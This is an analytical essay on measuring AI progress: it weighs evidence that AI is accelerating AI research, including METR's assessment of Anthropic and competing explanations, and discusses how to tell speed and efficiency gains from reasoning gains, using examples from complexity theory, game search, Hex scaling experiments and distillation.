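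The size of an ECI point is also arbitrary. Going from 140 to 150 is not necessarily as large an improvement as going from 130 to 140, and stretching the upper part of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. A sharp bend is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve, because smoothly rescaling the index multiplies the slopes just before and just after the bend by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But few models came out close enough to April 2024 to measure those two slopes. The 90% figure comes from longer periods on each side, so the choice of scale can still affect it.

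### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, provides evidence of a later acceleration at a single company. Staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staffing and AI use.

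METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

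The interval understates the uncertainty because it doesn't account for METR's choice of how to analyse the data. Reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's own estimates were too low in the past, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

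METR tentatively guesses that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress had gone from 15 to 30 points a year, for example, it would have reached only about 18 without AI. But METR thinks other factors probably mattered more than AI help in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

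Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could share its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything might not have settled the question. The redactions affect the 80% more than the doubling, because outsiders can use public models to roughly check the rate of progress but can learn very little from them about its cause.

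Anthropic had already described a similar speed-up in August, more cautiously. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version of Anthropic's risk report described AI's acceleration of the company's research as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Given this uncertainty, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific significance, but it could determine whether a safety rule applies.

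### A jump or a steeper line

A single very good model can make the trend in scores look steeper than it is. Suppose scores rise by 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds a further 6 points that later models keep. Over a year that includes the jump, scores rise by 21 points, or 1.4 times the normal rate. The following year, they rise by 15 points again.

The candidate for such a jump is Claude Mythos Preview, which was much stronger than Anthropic's other models of the time. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong contributor redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos. METR had argued against a jump with no lasting acceleration, and dprkay's lines agree, since they still need a steeper slope afterwards:

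| Analysis | Recent rate compared with earlier rate |
| --- | --- |
| METR, Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| dprkay, jump at Mythos and ten weeks' delay | 1.69 |

The delay gives a better model time to affect the research that uses it. dprkay guesses that the rate was about 1.5 for much of 2026 and has only recently reached 2. The models are too few, and their error margins too wide, to choose between these descriptions with much confidence. They lead to quite different forecasts, because a jump need not happen again.

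### AI help or later reinforcement learning

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist challenges METR's attribution by splitting ECI by company. The 2024 acceleration came mostly from OpenAI, whose models began improving about twice as fast and overtook the rest, so for a while the industry's top scores were OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their rate of improvement rose by a similar factor in late 2025.

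If AI help had doubled the pace on top of the earlier acceleration, the best models overall should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. OpenAI and Anthropic have each sped up once, by about a factor of two. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, which weren't good enough in 2024 to do much research. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's later acceleration shouldn't have the same cause as OpenAI's, namely large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

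The timing is a problem for this view. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before METR's break. For the view to hold, Anthropic would have to have scaled up reinforcement learning well after it started using it, which is possible, but the public data can't confirm it. As far as the public account goes, METR's finding about training computation doesn't rule this out, because a company can move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total any faster.

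METR and nostalgebraist may also disagree less than it seems. METR accepts that something other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, but Anthropic redacted the details. One Anthropic researcher quoted in the assessment favoured a non-AI explanation, which is blacked out. Reinforcement learning could have started the acceleration and AI help could have sustained it. dprkay suggests hiring as another possible cause, since two of the 11 researchers quoted mentioned it and one called it the biggest factor.

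The explanations lead to different expectations. Reinforcement learning already takes up a large share of training computation, and dprkay doubts that the share can double again, so any speed-up from it should level off. AI help should grow as models improve, which would keep making the line steeper. A few more generations of models would help distinguish between the explanations, particularly if Anthropic published how it divided its training computation.

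Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the AI explanation into a three-step loop. Better models do more research work, this work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Any step can be weak even if the others are strong. For instance, extra labour may have to wait for chips to run experiments. Davidson takes Anthropic's doubling, which happened without faster growth in computation, as evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the view that progress would reach a limit at several times today's pace. If AI did not do much of the work, then either discoveries became easier or something else grew faster, such as staff or computation for experiments.

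### More code and better software

The first step of Davidson's loop is the claim that work gets done faster, and much of the evidence for it comes from counting code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, this increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

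The step from eight to two allows for diminishing returns, because people write the most valuable code first. As a simple illustration (not Kwa's own model), suppose the second batch of code is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. Eight batches are then worth

$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{8} \approx 2.7$$

times as much as one. If value fell off faster than that, the gain could be well below two.

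The result of a study can depend on which output it measures. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, a 2026 study by He and colleagues, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, doubled per developer. The share that the firm later reversed didn't rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. But a developer with a target to meet can also split one change into two, which doesn't make either half more likely to be reversed. The study is good evidence that the firm got more pull requests, but weaker evidence that it got twice as much useful work.

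Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked further down the line. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. A release also needs design, review and testing, and faster coding doesn't shorten those. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changed, a 30% rise in releases would mean that coding had taken up a share $f$ of the work, where

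$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/2.8} = 1.3$$

This gives an $f$ of about 36%. The real share could be quite different, because activity isn't the same as speed and 180% is the top of the range. But the calculation shows that a large gain in coding is compatible with a small gain in releases.

AI research has similar steps between code and results, including waiting for training runs and deciding what to try next. A fixed goal such as the NanoGPT speedrun avoids part of the problem because it is scored on training time, not the amount of code. Releases measure finished work better than pull requests do, but they can also overstate the benefit. In Demirer, Musolff and Yang's data, downloads didn't rise to match the additional releases, so some of the new software may have found few users.

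## Cases where speed and reasoning cannot be separated

A reasoning gain requires a result that the older system did not reach. If the older system would eventually have reached every such result, a newer one can only reach them sooner or in fewer steps, which leaves no reasoning gains to measure. One of the oldest ideas in computer science seems to lead to this conclusion.

### The pencil-and-paper argument

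In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape by following fixed rules. The Church-Turing thesis holds that this machine can carry out any computation. Nobody can prove the thesis, because it defines what counts as a computation. But Šekrst and Skansi (2021) point out in *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* that every model of computation proposed since then has turned out to be equivalent to Turing's.

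A person with a pencil and enough paper can follow the same rules as a superintelligent machine. With unlimited time, this person could work out anything the machine could, so the machine's only advantages would be speed and memory.

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, just as pencil and paper have for centuries. If we lack something that no machine could supply, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world can't be explained, which Deutsch considers an appeal to the supernatural. The online discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI* quotes the passage.

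Deutsch makes a narrower claim than the general argument. In Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, he says that all the limits of our hardware are limits of speed and memory, but he treats software separately. Someone who speaks no Mandarin has suitable hardware but lacks the program. So two minds with equal hardware can still differ in what they can do, and a better program can still improve reasoning.

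Commenters on the passage from his book object that following rules is not understanding. One says that with an endless notebook he could probably compute an enormous number without grasping it in any useful way. That may be true, but it doesn't affect a definition based on results. More seriously, the argument assumes the person already has the right program. Someone without it could try every possible program, but the number of candidates doubles with each extra bit of length.

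Even with the program, a person working at ten seconds per operation would take about 63,000 years to do the 200 billion operations that a large language model may need for one token. With one slip in every 10,000 operations, the person would also make 20 million mistakes, and finding them would take longer still.

### Problems too large for speed

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that gaps this large are differences in kind. He compares reading a 400-page book with reading every possible book of that length. Complexity theory, his field, studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size $n$. It mainly distinguishes between running times that grow as a power of $n$, such as $n^2$, and those that grow exponentially, such as $2^n$.

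A computer 1,000 times as fast lets an $n^2$ method handle problems about 32 times as large in the same time. With a $2^n$ method, it raises the largest manageable $n$ by only about 10.

Šekrst and Skansi give the example of choosing 100 of 400 philosophers for conference housing when some pairs don't get along. They put the number of possible groups at $3 \times 10^{27}$, but the correct figure is about $2 \times 10^{96}$, which greatly strengthens their point. A supercomputer checking $10^{18}$ groups a second would need about $2 \times 10^{78}$ seconds to try them all, and the universe is about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old.

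They also point out that a program can reuse memory but not time. Stored answers can replace some of the time, as when a child uses a memorized multiplication table to work out 771 × 81. Aaronson describes an extreme case, a table that lists a suitable reply for every possible conversation up to some fixed length. A computer with this table could pass for a person, but the table would not fit in the observable universe. Under a definition based on results, the table would score perfectly, which is a good reason to count memory as part of the budget.

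Aaronson also gives an example of a problem that insight can solve but speed can't. The task is to put 21 pigeons into 20 holes with no more than one in each. A person sees at once that this is impossible, because there are more pigeons than holes. A program that tries every arrangement has $20!$ ways to place the first 20 pigeons, or about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$, and checking a billion a second would take 77 years. A machine 1,000 times as fast could handle only 22 holes in the same time, while counting the pigeons and holes works for any number. Researchers have proved that large classes of algorithms need exponential time for problems like this one.

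Counting the pigeons is an efficiency gain if time is unlimited, since it gives the same answer in fewer steps. But under any time limit that could be tested, it is a reasoning gain once there are enough pigeons. The pencil-and-paper argument therefore rules out reasoning gains only by assuming unlimited time, which no test can allow.

But this reply also has a weakness, because for many problems nobody has proved that a fast method doesn't exist. It is still unknown whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which is the P versus NP question. So a problem is often out of reach only for the methods known so far.

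### Two moves deeper or four

Board games show the same effect with smaller numbers. Suppose every position offers 30 moves, counting a turn by either player as one move. Looking $d$ moves ahead then means examining about $30^d$ positions, so a machine 1,000 times as fast can look

$$\frac{\log 1000}{\log 30} \approx 2.0$$

moves further ahead. If a better method cuts the choices to about 5.5 per position, the same increase in speed is worth $\log 1000 / \log 5.5$, or about four moves.

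The figure of 5.5 is the square root of 30, which is roughly what a standard technique called alpha-beta pruning achieves in the best case. It stops examining a move once it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has. It chooses a move as good as the full search would, so at a given depth it is purely an efficiency gain. The size of the gain depends on the depth:

| Moves ahead | Positions, full search | Positions, pruned search | Equivalent speed-up |
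| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 900 | 30 | 30 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 900 | 900 |
| 8 | 660 billion | 810,000 | 810,000 |
| 12 | $5.3 \times 10^{17}$ | 730 million | 730 million |

Like the scale-dependent improvements in training methods, pruning has no single speed-up factor.

A computer that checks a billion positions a second takes 17 years to look 12 moves ahead with the full search and 0.7 seconds with the pruned one. Suppose a puzzle can only be solved by looking 12 moves ahead. If the testers stop after a day, only the pruned search solves it, so pruning counts as a reasoning gain. If they could wait 17 years, both searches would solve it and the testers would record an efficiency gain instead.

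Faster hardware can also appear to improve reasoning. A machine 1,000 times as fast finishes the full search in about six days, so with a one-week limit it solves a puzzle that the old machine could not. Counting positions instead of days shows the program is no better than before.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom has a different reply. He holds that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others. According to *Superintelligence 5*, he distinguishes a form's *direct reach*, the tasks it is suited to, from its *indirect reach*, the tasks it could manage by first creating one of the other forms. The forms differ only in direct reach. For example, a very fast human-like mind might be unable to solve some problem itself, but it could spend what feels to it like centuries designing a better mind that can.

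This works only for minds that are already good enough to start the process. Vinge's dog could think for a thousand years without designing a more intelligent mind. For systems above that threshold, a speed gain can turn into a reasoning gain, given enough time.

Most benchmarks measure direct reach because their budgets are too small for a system to build its successor. As budgets grow, testers will need to decide whether an agent may train another model and submit that model's answers. If they allow it, they should count the computation used for training against the agent's budget. Otherwise the agent could look better than a competitor only because it used more computation.

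### Search in place of training

The same improvement can come from more training before a game or more search during it. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players place tokens to connect their own sides of the board.

Jones used AlphaZero, a method that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. He trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then varied how much they searched during play. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation allowed about a 15-fold cut in computation during play with no loss of strength, until the search was down to a single position. At that rate, cutting the search from 512 positions to one with a network of the same size would take about 200 times as much training.

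Wherever this trade holds, more training shifts the capability curve left by a factor of 15, so it counts as an efficiency gain during play. It can still bring a reasoning gain if the new player reaches a strength that the old one did not reach with any tested amount of search.

Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson repeated and extended the Hex experiment for Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. For weak players, cutting training compute tenfold required about 40 times as much search. For strong players, cutting it 40-fold required only about 13 times as much search. Within about 500 Elo points of perfect play, a larger network was not enough to improve play further without more search. At perfect play, training and search could no longer be traded for each other.

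The rate also depends on how easy it is to check the answers. Where checking is easy, as in formal proofs, Villalobos and Atkinson expected that five to six orders of magnitude more computation per problem could replace three to four orders of magnitude of training computation. Where checking is hard, about 1.5 orders replaced one in their model, close to the later measurement of 1.4 for language models. On a proof, a weaker model given far more computation may therefore do as well as a much better-trained one, and one can't tell from a single score which model produced it.

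Training can also reduce the computation needed to use a model later. One method repeatedly removes the least important fifth of a network's remaining connections and retrains the network. Cutting a network to a tenth of its size this way takes about 4.5 times as much computation as the original training. This can be worthwhile for a heavily used model even if its answers don't improve.

Jones found no sudden jumps in playing strength at Hex as computation increased. He had thought a jump might mark a key insight, so the smooth curves give some support to the view that better play in Hex is just a matter of more computation. But a rating averages over many positions and could hide sudden improvements on particular ones.

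### Training on a slower model's answers

Distillation trains one system to quickly give answers that another system reached through long thinking. AlphaZero does this using games it plays against itself. Its search chooses better moves than its network would alone, and training teaches the network to imitate those moves. Searching with the improved network then produces even better moves, and the cycle repeats.

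The untrained network plays at random, but with enough search even it could play perfectly, because searching every possible game to its end requires no judgement. A 9×9 board has up to $3^{81}$ arrangements of tokens, or about $4 \times 10^{38}$, so nobody could run that search. Jones's fastest model learned almost perfect play on this board in about three hours on one graphics card. This is an efficiency gain compared with unlimited search, but a reasoning gain compared with any search the untrained network could finish.

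Language models can learn from slower models in the same way, and whether the result counts as an efficiency gain or a reasoning gain depends on the baseline. Suppose a large model solves a problem in an hour, and a small model trained on its answers solves similar problems in a minute. The small model shows an efficiency gain over the large one, but a reasoning gain over its own earlier version, which failed at every budget tested.

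The small model's cost depends on whether it includes the large model's work in producing training answers. If the large model costs $10 per answer and writes 100,000 answers for training, those answers cost $1 million. If the small model then costs $0.10 per answer, it saves $9.90 each time and recovers the $1 million after about 101,000 answers. Until then, comparing only the cost per answer leaves out most of the money spent on the small model.

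Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, distinguishes between extra computation that improves the answers customers get and extra computation that a laboratory feeds back into training. In the second case, customers may see a fast model but can't tell how much slow thinking went into it. Ruiloba Portilla finds that language models meet some of the conditions for repeating this process in a cycle. Models are shrinking by roughly half every 15 months relative to the size that would make the best use of their training computation, so large numbers of answers are becoming cheaper to produce. But he notes that the public data can't show whether laboratories are running such a cycle.

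### Many copies in place of one better thinker

A company that wants more work from its AI can run more copies or train a better model. In an example from Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*, a company uses $10^{26}$ FLOP for training and $10^{26}$ for running the model. Doubling the number of copies doubles the output and raises the total to $3 \times 10^{26}$. Doubling the training computation instead gives the same output for the same total, because the better model needs less computation for each piece of work. Someone who knew only the company's output and total computation couldn't tell which it had chosen. Training can be traded for running more copies over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude.

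Copies can also replace a better thinker on a single problem, as repeated attempts do in a pass@k test, unless they all share the same blind spot. Extra copies don't help much in the game example either, where 1,000 machines splitting one full search can look at most two moves further ahead.

In the board game Hex, a player with twice as much computation as its opponent won about two-thirds of the time. Jones notes that the same would happen if each player drew random numbers, with twice the computation giving twice as many draws, and the highest number won. A better player might then be much like a larger group of equally good players, each suggesting a strategy. Jones adds that the matching win rates may be just a coincidence.

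Human science provides weaker evidence. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter estimated that the number of scientists rose by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while significant advances per scientist fell by about as much, so the total number of major advances stayed about the same. The commenter blamed poor organisation, saying that researchers can't read or absorb most of what others publish. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, in which case progress would have slowed badly without the extra people. Both explanations fit a count of discoveries, so the count can't show how well many minds substitute for a better one.

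### Tasks with deadlines

On some tasks, a system that is too slow cannot succeed at all. One example is a robot balancing a one-metre pole with a weight at the top. If the pole starts one degree off vertical, it leans by about 1.05 degrees after a tenth of a second, and the robot can easily correct it. After a full second it leans by about 11 degrees, and by two seconds it has fallen over. A program that takes two seconds to choose each correction will always fail, but the same program may succeed every time on a machine 20 times as fast.

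When a program fails to balance a pole on an old machine but succeeds on a faster one, the gain is in speed because the program hasn't changed. But it also fits the definition of a reasoning gain, since the older system never balanced the pole and can't be given more time. In a simulation, however, testers can separate the two by slowing the pole down by a factor of 20 and running the program on the old machine. If the program now balances the pole, the older system lacked only speed.

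Repairing software before an attack allows a similar test. Suppose attackers will start exploiting a flaw in five days. A system that needs eight days to write and test a repair finishes too late, while the same system at twice the speed finishes in four. Testers can give the slower system a copy of the flawed program and let it finish. If its repair works, the difference in results was due to speed. Unlike a late correction to a falling pole, a late repair still protects any computers that the attackers haven't reached, so a pass-or-fail score would understate the slower system's value.

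Removing the time limit identifies the cause of the gain, but it doesn't help anyone who needs the job done on time. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett concluded from cases like these that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. He argued that a creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond is not intelligent in practice, however complex its brain.

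Dennett imagines two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans tied together with string and about a million times slower than the other. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, so he argues that we may call it a mind and deny that title to the slow one. The speed a mind needs depends on how fast things happen around it. If everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, a mind could slow down by the same factor and lose nothing.

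Dennett used this argument to suggest that digital computers might never control clever behaviour in real time, though he admitted it was not conclusive. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. LineShine now performs about 2,200 times Sejnowski's figure on LINPACK. This doesn't settle whether digital computers are fast enough, because Dennett also considered that molecules inside each neuron might do much of the computing, which would make the estimate far too low.

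Dennett's case for including speed in intelligence is strong for time-sensitive tasks. It is much weaker for a mathematical proof, which is just as good if it arrives a year later. His case also doesn't show that speed and reasoning are the same thing. To set up his example of the two machines, he has to hold the program fixed and change only its speed, which is how a tester isolates a speed gain.

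### How to report a mixed case

A report on a mixed case should state the budget, including its unit and whether it covers memory, stored answers, other models' work and all the copies that ran. It should also state the full range of budgets tested for both systems and whether the older system was still improving at the largest budget.

The report should then name the change most likely to alter the verdict and, if possible, include a test of it:

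| Case | Test | Result that would change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The old program fails at the largest budget | Run it for longer, or estimate how long it would need | It succeeds, so the gain is in efficiency |
| A small model learned from a larger one | Compare it with its teacher as well as with its earlier version | The teacher already solves the same problems, so the gain over the teacher is in efficiency |
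| Many copies beat a single system | Give the single system the same total computation | It does as well, so the copies' advantage was a larger budget |
| Only the faster system meets a deadline | Stop the clock for the slower one | It succeeds, so the gain is in speed |

For the game program with pruning, the report might read: "We tested both programs at a billion positions per second, with time limits from one second to one day. The new program solved the 12-move puzzle in under a second, and the old one failed at every limit. We call this a reasoning gain for time limits of up to one day. We estimate that the old program would need 17 years, so with a limit that long we would call the gain an efficiency gain."
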